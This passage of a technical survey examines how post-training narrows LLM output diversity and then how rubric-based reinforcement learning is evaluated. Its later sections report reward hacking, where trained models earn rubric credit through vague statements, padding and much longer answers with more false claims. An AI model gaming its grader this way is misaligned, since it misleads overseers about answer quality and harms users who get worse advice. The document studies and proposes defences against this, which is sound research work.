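Models can also reduce the variety of human writing. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. Most are Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. For these three collections, the study tracked the monthly variance of a writing-complexity score from 2018 on. In all three, the variance began to trend downward or declined faster after ChatGPT's release.

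Many other things changed in those years, and the variance for the abstracts was already falling. Estimated AI use predicted later falls in variance for the abstracts and the stories, but not for the news articles. The evidence for the stories is thin because the test used a 20-month lookback in a series of only 83 months.

The controlled experiment is more convincing. The researchers took 1,000 Reddit texts and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them with neutral instructions. They report that the rewriting cut the variance in complexity by 21 to 50 per cent. The table shows the change for two of their instructions.

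| Model | Abstracts, "rephrase" | Abstracts, "fix grammar" | Reddit, "rephrase" | Reddit, "fix grammar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | −29% | +23% | −51% | −24% |

Variance fell in 11 of the 12 cases. In the other, Llama's grammar corrections made the abstracts more varied. Two of the falls are smaller than the reported range, and one of those could be due to chance. Variance also exaggerates the effect somewhat because it squares the differences between texts. A fall of 21 to 50 per cent in variance is a fall of 11 to 29 per cent in standard deviation.

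The result concerns style, since the rewritten texts kept most of their meaning. In 87 per cent of cases, the similarity between a text and its rewritten version was above 0.95. This figure needs a baseline too, such as the similarity of two unrelated Reddit stories. A set of texts can thus become more uniform while keeping all its ideas, and counting ideas would not detect the change. The experiment doesn't show how varied these models' writing is when they write from scratch, and all three models are now several generations old.

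### What a higher temperature costs

Raising the temperature makes output less repetitive but also adds mistakes. Rosmine's post shows both effects in ordinary SFT models. Rosmine fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 185,000 web texts, then used them to generate new ones at four temperatures. Rosmine sells a training service based on a proprietary method, but the figures below are for the SFT baseline, which doesn't use that method.

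| Source | Three sentences in a row start with the same word | Contains non-English characters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, temperature 0.7 | 53.3% | 1.0% |
| SFT model, temperature 0.8 | 43.8% | 3.2% |
| SFT model, temperature 0.9 | 29.9% | 9.1% |
| SFT model, temperature 1.0 | 16.3% | 36.5% |
| Human texts | 17.4% | 0.1% |

At a temperature of 1.0, the model repeats sentence openings about as often as people do, but more than a third of its texts contain stray characters, such as a Chinese or Korean word in an English sentence. At 0.7, the stray characters nearly disappear, but the model repeats openings three times as often as people do. No temperature in the table comes close to the human figures in both columns.

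The errors build up because the model has more chances to make one in a long text. If each token has a one in 2,200 chance of introducing a stray character, 36 per cent of 1,000-token texts will contain at least one. A stricter top-p setting should prevent many of these errors, though it also excludes some unusual but good choices.

Even when it causes no errors, a higher temperature may not add the kind of variety users want. The model might write "drifts" instead of "flows" but still use a river as the metaphor. Hatzel's result for stories suggests that a higher temperature can likewise change a story's wording without changing its plot.

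The trade-off also affects comparisons between checkpoints. Running both at the same temperature shows what users would get, but one checkpoint's answers may be less varied and contain fewer errors only because of that setting. It helps to run each at several temperatures and record both the effective number of ideas and the share of answers with obvious errors. Suppose that at temperature 1.0 the SFT checkpoint has five effective ideas and errors in 10 per cent of its answers, while the preference-tuned checkpoint has two ideas and errors in 1 per cent. If the tuned checkpoint reaches three ideas at temperature 1.3, where its error rate is also 10 per cent, then a higher temperature recovers one of the three lost ideas. Recovering the other two would take a different prompt or a change in training.

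## Finding the training stage that makes output generic

Measuring the variety of a model's answers at every checkpoint shows which training stage reduced it. If twenty answers from the base model contain eight distinct ideas, twenty from the SFT checkpoint contain three and twenty from the preference-tuned checkpoint contain two, then SFT caused most of the loss. But the checkpoints also differ in prompt format, answer length and coherence, and each of these can change the count.

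### Making the checkpoints comparable

When all checkpoints are run at the same temperature, it may suit some better than others. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, ran all their models at 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. They measured spread as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between answers to the same prompt. Using 0.6 instead of 1.0 reduced the base model's spread by 11 per cent, far less than the losses they found after tuning.

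Prompt format is harder to equalise. Tuned models normally receive a chat template, a set of markers around the user's message, while base models receive plain text. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Yun and others in which the template itself reduced variety. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave three base models and their tuned versions the same plain text. AI-text detectors still flagged the tuned models' writing much more often, so the format explained only part of the difference in style. The tuned models also wrote worse without their template, which is another reason to run them in both formats.

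Two long answers about exercise will probably both mention heart disease, while two short ones may name different benefits. To control for this, Anand and colleagues kept only texts within 20 per cent of the length of a matching human text. Karouzos and colleagues found no pattern between answer length and spread across tasks, but this doesn't rule out an effect of length between checkpoints.

Quality is the most important thing to check when measuring diversity, because incoherent text is also varied. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) trained small models from scratch with a term in the loss that rewards spread-out predictions. At the strongest setting, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.28 to 0.80, and perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 48 to 787. Random words would also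 raise both measures, so these results don't establish Mahapatra's claim that the change reflects more diversity and not lower quality.

A simple control is to count distinct ideas only in acceptable answers. Suppose readers who don't know which model wrote each answer accept 8 of the base model's 20 answers and all 20 of the tuned model's. The 8 base answers contain five distinct ideas, and the 20 tuned answers contain three. To compare samples of equal size, the developer repeatedly draws 8 of the tuned answers at random and averages the number of distinct ideas per draw. If the average is two, tuning reduced the number of ideas in 8 acceptable answers from five to two.

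### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3 7B, whose developers publish the checkpoint from every stage. Three lineages start from the same base model.

| Lineage | SFT data | Later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Think | 2.3 million answers with written-out reasoning, from two models (QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1) | DPO, then reinforcement learning |
| Instruct | 2.2 million answers without reasoning, from several sources, including three GPT models | DPO, then reinforcement learning |
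| RL-Zero | None | Reinforcement learning only, in six versions |

The 15 tasks cover summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories, contested topics and real user requests. Each model usually answered 500 prompts, 16 times each, and the researchers removed the reasoning before scoring the answers. They used four measures: the spread of the answers' embeddings, an effective number of distinct answers, the variety of word sequences, and a classifier's estimate of how much the answers contradict each other. Only three of these are independent, because the effective number is calculated from the same embeddings as the spread.

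The table gives the change in spread at each stage as a percentage of the base model's spread. The rows for open-ended tasks are averages calculated from the paper's separate results for general instructions, stories, contested topics and user requests.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
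| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | – | – | −7 | 93% |
| Think, four open-ended tasks | −60 | −5 | +3 | 39% |
| Instruct, four open-ended tasks | −56 | −10 | −2 | 33% |

On open-ended tasks, the Think and Instruct lineages both lost most of their spread at SFT. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that Think collapses at SFT and Instruct at DPO, but that describes the full set of tasks. Instruct's large DPO losses came from news summarization, mathematics, predicting program output, and factual questions.

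Some of those drops in spread at DPO came with better answers. On one set of news articles, Instruct's spread fell from 0.22 to 0.08 at DPO, while the share of its summaries that an LLM judge preferred to the reference rose from 20 to 95 per cent. On the factual questions, spread halved but accuracy didn't improve.

Reinforcement learning restored 11 points of spread to Think's summaries of those articles but removed 37 from Instruct's answers to school mathematics problems. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, partly because it changed so little. An LLM judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time, compared with 97 per cent for the finished Think and Instruct models.

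For stories, the effective number of distinct answers fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both lineages, but Think's score for word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that tuned models use varied wording for the same content. Alternatively, the base model may repeat itself within a story, which would lower its score. Either way, counting distinct words would have suggested that tuning made the stories more varied.

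The researchers also separated lost variety from lost mistakes by measuring spread among correct answers only. The outcome depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Instructions with checkable conditions | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

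Most of the variety in the base model's programs consisted of errors, but for instructions, tuning removed variety among correct answers. For advice and fiction, readers would have to filter out the bad outputs themselves.

A last test had the Think models answer without reasoning first, to check whether the reasoning format made their answers alike. Spread barely recovered for stories and user requests but roughly doubled on all three summarising tasks, according to figures from Karouzos and colleagues, who nevertheless report no recovery on any task. The summaries were also much worse, so the extra spread may be of little use.

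### Why the source of the SFT data matters

Two million example answers can still cover a narrow range if only two models wrote them. If both models open their stories with a woman waking alone, more examples just reinforce that opening. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this is why Think lost more variety at SFT than Instruct, and they recommend using answers from several models with different training.

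The evidence for this is only suggestive, because Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62 per cent of the base model's spread. The second round of SFT, on broader data, raised spread from 38 to 62 per cent of the base level, but the gain was small for stories (0.24 to 0.28), and spread fell on user requests (0.16 to 0.13). The two datasets also differ in more than the number of teachers, since only one includes reasoning. A cleaner test would train copies of one base model on the same prompts, with answers from one, two or eight teachers.

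*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence that SFT data narrows output. Models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and an LLM labeled eight features of each story, such as its location and the main character's name. The more closely a model fitted its SFT data, the less varied these labels were, and adding SFT examples reduced the variety further. Larger models may therefore lose more variety because they fit the data better. In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, story variety increased with model size among base models but decreased with size among tuned models.

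### Fiction becomes more even

A story can also be generic within itself, for example if it moves from topic to topic at a steady pace. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this at four training stages of an OLMo 32B model in *Narrative Flattening*. They cut human stories off at 40, 60, 80 or 90 per cent of their length and had each checkpoint write five continuations. The stories came from *The New Yorker* (3,023), a writing workshop (230) and a free publishing site (100).

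For pace, they measured the distance in meaning between each sentence and the next, then divided the standard deviation of these jumps by their average. A passage that stays on one subject and then leaps to another scores high, and one that moves in equal steps scores low. They also used embeddings designed to capture style and ignore content. These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
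|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variance in style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Variance in style among continuations of one story (base = 1) | – | 1 | 0.83 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.37–0.43 |

The last two rows point to different stages. SFT removed most of the variance in style across stories, but DPO removed most of it among continuations of the same story. The step from the base model to SFT also changes the format from plain text to the chat template, as Li and colleagues warn, so the effect of DPO is less confounded. In the Olmo 3 study, stories lost most of their spread at SFT, but that study measured meaning more than style. Perhaps SFT narrows what stories are about and preference tuning narrows how the model writes them.

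The finished model also continued all three kinds of story in much the same style, so its output was generic in the sense that it would fit many other prompts. The largest difference in style (squared MMD) was 0.61 between the human collections and 0.01 between the model's continuations of them.

Li and colleagues reject the idea that tuning removes excess as a good editor does. They argue partly that tuning overshoots and leaves the model further from human writers than the base model was, but their figures don't support this. Human writers expressed conflict in about 20 per cent of sentences, the base model in 47 per cent and the final model in 7.5 per cent, so the final model is closer to the human rate. For emotionally neutral sentences, the rates were 29, 13 and 45 per cent respectively, so the two models are equally far from human writers. Li and colleagues' other argument is stronger.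 *The New Yorker* is professionally edited, but the model's continuations differ more from its stories than from those in the other two collections.

The comparison across stories is between one model and many human authors, and a single author's stories would also vary less than a whole magazine's. The drop in variance among continuations of the same story doesn't have this problem. No readers judged whether the flatter continuations were worse. Three other model families also became more even and less emotional after tuning, but Li and colleagues compared only the base and finished versions of those models, so those results don't show which stage caused the change.

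### How a taste for the familiar would narrow output

SFT involves no judging, but preference tuning may narrow output further if the judges prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and show how it would lead to mode collapse, the concentration of a model's answers on a few likely ones. They assume that the reward for an answer has two parts:

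$$r(x,y)=u(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $u$ is the answer's real quality, and $\alpha$ is how strongly judges reward text that the reference model finds likely. The best solution for preference tuning, given in the first section, multiplies the reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Substituting this reward gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{u(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\beta}\right)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{u(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

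because $\exp\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}\log\pi\big)$ is the same as $\pi^{\alpha/\beta}$. Among equally good answers the last factor is constant, so tuning simply raises each reference probability to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$, which is above one whenever $\alpha$ is positive.

Suppose a model compares time to a river in 60 per cent of its answers and to a thief in the other 40 per cent, and the two metaphors are equally good. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, each share is raised to the power of three. The new ratio is $0.6^3$ to $0.4^3$, so the river's share rises to 77 per cent and the thief's falls to 23 per cent. This can happen even if no judge thinks the river is the better metaphor, because a slight preference for the familiar decides between answers that are otherwise tied. Such ties are common in open-ended tasks.

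To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The more predictable answer in each pair, as scored by a large base model, tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. With two base models, $\alpha$ was 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below average predictability to one above raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

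In four more preference datasets, the chosen answer was the more predictable one 54 to 62 per cent of the time. GPT-4 labelled one of these datasets, so it is not evidence about people's preferences. The pairs in all four were also not matched for correctness. Even in HelpSteer, a clumsy or badly organised answer would be both less predictable and less helpful, so part of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

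The bias also looks too weak to explain the collapse of long answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of $m$ tokens, their estimate therefore implies a power of $1+\alpha/(m\beta)$.

| Answer | $\beta$ | Power | 60 and 40 per cent become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.1 | 1.03 | 60.3 and 39.7 |
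| 20 tokens | 0.1 | 1.29 | 63 and 37 |
| 20 tokens | 0.01 | 3.85 | 83 and 17 |

The measured bias could make one-line jokes and metaphors less varied if the penalty for drifting from the reference model is weak, but it would hardly affect a page of advice. Its effect could be larger if reward models exaggerate it, as they exaggerate people's tolerance of vague answers.

Other evidence is mixed. In tests by Nik Khah and Bahreini, tuned models acting as judges showed almost no preference for predictable stories. But Li and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to preference data rather than pretraining text.

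Typicality bias can't explain the losses at SFT, which are often larger than those at preference tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured the spread of poems from successive checkpoints of Tülu 3 70B. The spread was 45.4 per cent for the base model, 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO, so about 70 per cent of the total loss came before preference tuning.

### Testing whether the variety is still there

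A model that always gives the same answer may still be able to produce others. Zhang and colleagues' Verbalized Sampling prompt asks for five answers, each with a probability, sampled at random from all the answers the model might give. A variant asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10. They reason that the most likely reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while the most likely reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set.

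On the poems, this prompt gave a spread of about 30 per cent at every tuned stage of Tülu 3. After DPO, that is two thirds of the base model's spread, compared with less than a quarter for the ordinary prompt, so much of the variety was evidently still in the model. This also weakens Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that no change made during generation can solve the problem alone, since the only such change they tested was switching off reasoning.

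A request for five answers at once already discourages repetition, so the stated probabilities may not be what helps. Zhang and colleagues had people rate how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
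| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all the gain for jokes, but asking for probabilities added more than the list did for poems and stories. Springer and colleagues, who did not ask for probabilities, also found that asking for several varied answers helped but left tuned models less varied than their base models.

To use this as a diagnostic, a developer can send the prompt to each checkpoint in 20 separate conversations and take one answer at random from each list. Pooling whole lists would be misleading, because a checkpoint that repeats the same list of five jokes every time would seem to produce varied output. Running the test again with a prompt that asks for five answers without probabilities shows what asking for probabilities adds.

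If the ideas come back, changing the prompt may be enough. Otherwise, the developer probably has to return to an earlier checkpoint and change the training data. Quality is worth checking in both cases, since the more elaborate request lowered the quality of smaller models' poems. That request also makes the output longer, which takes more time and money.

### Whether base models already sound like AI

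Mahapatra argues that tuning does not cause the "AI voice". Mahapatra counted 24 features, such as bullet points, headers, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in texts from 13 models, and divided each feature's rate by its rate in a large collection of human documents. Base models' rates were also far from the human rates, and none of four comparisons between a base model and its tuned version was statistically significant (all p > 0.25).

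| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 |

The ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs. A test on 24 features with very different ratios has little power to detect a change, so a non-significant result doesn't show that tuning had no effect. The averages are also easily skewed. Most of the 104.6 average comes from headers, which the tuned OLMo model used about 2,100 times as often as its human baseline. Headers were about 800 times rarer in that baseline than in the one used for the other models.

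The choice of human text matters even more. All 15 prompts asked for expository writing, such as a detailed analysis of remote work, but the human baseline included every kind of document. A person writing such an analysis would also use more lists and conclusions than appear on the average web page. Mahapatra recognises this problem and calls it context shift, but the ratios still can't show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the type of writing. The study also didn't compare a model's answers with one another, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that tuning makes those answers more alike.

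Anand and colleagues used a better-matched baseline, comparing human, base-model and tuned-model continuations of the same opening passages from news, fiction, essays, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They screened out incoherent base-model texts. The remaining base-model continuations shared more word sequences with a large body of older human text than the tuned models' did, and nearly all the detectors flagged them less often. So base models may overuse some phrases, but tuning adds a recognisable style of its own.

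### Locating the style inside the model

Anand and colleagues then looked for this style in the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. They averaged a layer's activations while the tuned model was writing and subtracted the base model's average, which gave a direction along which the two models differ. As the tuned model wrote new text, they removed the part of its activations that lay along this direction. They chose the layer where this removal most reduced detection on 25 sample texts, then tested removal at that layer on 500 others.

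Removing a single direction made detectors flag the text less often for most of the 11 tuned models, while removing random directions had almost no such effect. The altered text also had fewer headings and stock phrases. An LLM judge rated it somewhat less fluent and relevant than ordinary tuned output, but better than the base model's. For many models, then, a single direction accounts for much of the style and some of the quality.

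The effect was weak in the tuned versions of OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose model families have published checkpoints that make it possible to study training stage by stage. The method also doesn't show whether the style comes from example answers, preference labels or the chat template. The main tests measured detection, so they can't show whether the altered model produces more ideas or only expresses the same ones in plainer prose.

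### Keeping the range of subjects through SFT

Springer and colleagues' repair separates what an answer is about from how the model writes it. Let $z$ be a short plan for the answer, such as its topic and the people in it. The probability of an answer is then

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

where $R$ is the probability of choosing plan $z$ and $Q$ is the probability of writing $y$ from that plan. Ordinary SFT changes both. If nearly all the example stories take place in villages, the model learns to write better stories and to set them in villages. The repair is meant to change only $Q$:

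1. During pretraining, each document begins with notes on its topic, field, main action and the people or things it mentions. The model learns to predict the notes as well as the text.
2. During SFT, each example answer comes with such notes, but the loss leaves out the notes' tokens, so the model isn't trained to choose the subjects in the SFT data.
3. When a user sends a prompt, the model first writes its own notes and then an answer that follows them.

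On the "Once upon a time" stories, the method closed about 85 per cent of the gap in variety between ordinary SFT and the base model, using a model with 2.5 billion parameters. Models trained with the method also produced more varied output than those trained with ordinary SFT on three other sets of prompts.

Leaving the notes out of the loss doesn't guarantee that $R$ stays the same, because the model uses the same parameters to write notes and answers. A developer can check this by comparing the notes before and after SFT. The larger obstacle is that the method begins in pretraining, so it can't quickly fix a finished model. Springer and colleagues also tried a related method that takes less compute, in which an ordinary tuned model brainstorms ideas and then writes from them, but its stories remained much less varied than the base model's.

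## Retraining with a rubric and checking the result

Besides editing SFT examples or preference pairs, a developer can train the model directly on the scores a grader gives its answers using a rubric. The grader doesn't need an answer key, because it only has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. But the model may learn to raise its score without writing better answers, which is called reward hacking, so the developer needs to test the new model separately before replacing the old one.

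### From criteria to a training signal

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the basic method. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers (16 in their experiments), and an LLM judge checks every answer against every criterion. Let $c_j$ be 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w_j$ be the criterion's weight. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

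$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each answer with the rest of its group. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Here is a group of three invented answers to the exercise question.

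| Criterion | Weight | Short, specific answer | Vague answer | Long answer with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives three benefits, each with a named disease or bodily change | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Makes none of the errors on a list, such as fat turning into muscle | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives a weekly target between 150 and 300 minutes | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
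| Advantage | | +0.93 | −1.39 | +0.46 |

The average reward is 0.6, so training favours the specific answer and discourages the vague one. It also favours the long answer, including its claim that fat turns into muscle, because that answer scores enough on the other two criteria to stay above the average. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

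Yu and colleagues avoid this kind of compensation by setting the whole reward to zero when an answer fails an essential criterion. If the error criterion is essential, the advantages become +1.31, −0.20 and −1.11. This penalizes the long answer heavily for its false claim but leaves the vague answer close to average, so training discourages vagueness much less. Making the first criterion essential as well would give both bad answers a reward of zero.

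### Gains over SFT and DPO

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and tested it on 1,000 others. In the rubric runs below, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of adding up weights.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
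| Reinforcement learning, marks without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, marks by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, model-written rubrics | 32.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, human-written rubrics | 34.8% |

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports an even larger gain, from 26.1 per cent for the base model to 41.8 after SFT and 71.7 after GRPO. But GRPO had trained the model to raise this same kind of rubric score. Gunjal and colleagues' study has a similar overlap between training and testing, because GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both.

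Rubric scores can also be used to choose the pairs for DPO. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) did this with 130,000 real instructions, each with its own checklist. On InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.1 before training and 84.1 after it. DPO with pairs chosen by two ordinary reward models reached 82.0 and 83.5, so the checklists added little there. SFT on a larger model's answers lowered the score to 73.5. The checklist version was the only one to improve on all five benchmarks in the study. For creative writing, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports nearly equal scores for three methods: 39.0 for DPO with a trained rubric grader, 39.3 for repeated rounds of it, and 38.8 for Gunjal and colleagues' method.

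SFT can do much better with better examples. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained by SFT on the best of six answers, chosen by rubric score, averaged 45.0 over seven benchmarks, against 45.6 with rubric-based reinforcement learning. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 49.9 and 50.4. This makes SFT, the cheaper method, a good first choice for a developer who already has a rubric. A developer can also train the model to write without the rubric as it would with the rubric in view. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), this method beat GRPO on three base models and needed no outside judge during training.

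Human judgments provide better evidence than rubric scores. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans. A plan met a rubric criterion only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, one of which required a detailed, specific solution. In early runs the plans became much longer, so the researchers capped their length. Machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from the trained model and the original model, and preferred the trained model's plans for 70 per cent of research goals. They didn't compare it with any other model, so the study doesn't show that rubric training beats SFT or DPO.

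### Training scores that part from an independent panel's

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked changes over the course of training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. They ran each experiment once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the same answers against the same rubrics. A criterion counted as met in the panel's score only if all three models agreed.

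Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the training grader had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
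| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical model: start, best, end | 21.4, 29.3, 27.7 | 21.4, 31.9, 31.6 |

With the weak grader, the training score rose until the end of the run, or nearly the end. The panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Scores on HealthBench, which has its own rubrics and used a different grader, similarly peaked and then declined. The model still finished well above its starting point on that test, so training with the weak grader improved its answers before making them worse. In medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the exploitation rate rose by about the same amount.

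The rising rate may overstate the trend somewhat, because once a model has made the easy improvements, grading errors will make up a larger share of new credits even if the grader makes no more of them than before. The panel is also no more accurate than the strong grader. Against human experts' pass or fail labels, the panel members and GPT-OSS-120B all had F1 scores of about 79 to 81, while GPT-4o-mini had 75 to 76. The panel is useful mainly because the model never trained against it.

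A developer without a panel can get a warning sign by having the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then calculating how much less likely those answers are without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

### Three grading errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit but no panel member did. Language models described the cases and sorted them into three types. The examples here are invented.

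| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Names a disease that exercise helps prevent and says how much it lowers the risk." | "Exercise lowers the risk of heart disease." |
| Implied claim taken as stated | 34.6% | "States that 150 minutes of moderate activity a week is enough for most adults to benefit." | "Most adults benefit from meeting the weekly target." |
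| Loose topical match | 29.4% | "States that London's bus conductors had less heart disease than the drivers." | "Research on transport workers shows how much activity matters." |

In each case the vaguer sentence earns full credit and is easier to write. A model trained this way can therefore drift back toward vague answers while its specificity score rises. Loose matching also rewards padding. If a passing mention of a topic earns credit, the model can add a sentence on every topic a rubric is likely to cover.

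The mix of errors hardly changed during training, and differed little between subjects and graders, although the weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one. Further training with the weak grader mostly produced more of the same errors. Mahmoud and colleagues see the stable mix as a sign that rubric grading has basic limits. The mix may also reflect the rubrics, which all came from one collection, since a grader can give partial credit for a compound criterion only if the rubric contains one. Splitting such criteria should remove many of the errors in the first row. Making the grader quote the words that meet the criterion may help with those in the other two rows.

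### Rubrics that reward only what an answer contains

A more accurate grader can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. After the medical run with the strong grader, three judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent.

| Rating without the rubric | Before training | After training |
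|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 per cent to errors or other things it should avoid. After training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the score on criteria asking for safety disclaimers rose from 26 to 60 per cent. The answers contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false didn't rise when the trained model scored higher on the content criteria. Much of the increase in false claims therefore seems to come from the model saying more.

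The judges had instructions to mark down padding and to rate a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors, which probably widened the gap. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. No humans read the answers in either comparison.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same problem in medicine but not in every field. After training, its 4-billion-parameter model scored higher on the rubric (32.1, up from 26.6) but lower on physicians' criteria that training had not used (26.0, down from 54.1). The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. But on writing tasks, two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model.

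### Making the reward harder to exploit

Stopping training earlier is the simplest remedy. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded an 8-billion-parameter model every 20 steps with a judge that was not used in training. The model's medical score from this judge peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising. In science, the separate judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, so training with a rubric can also make output generic.

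Their own remedy leaves out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always raises the score. With half of the criteria left out, the average score late in training rose from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. Both scores are still below the ordinary run's peak, so dropping criteria does not replace stopping training in time.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead sorts the criteria into two to five groups and credits a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Halving the maximum answer length had almost no effect (27.1). SFT on the answers chosen by rubric score reached 66.3, the best result.

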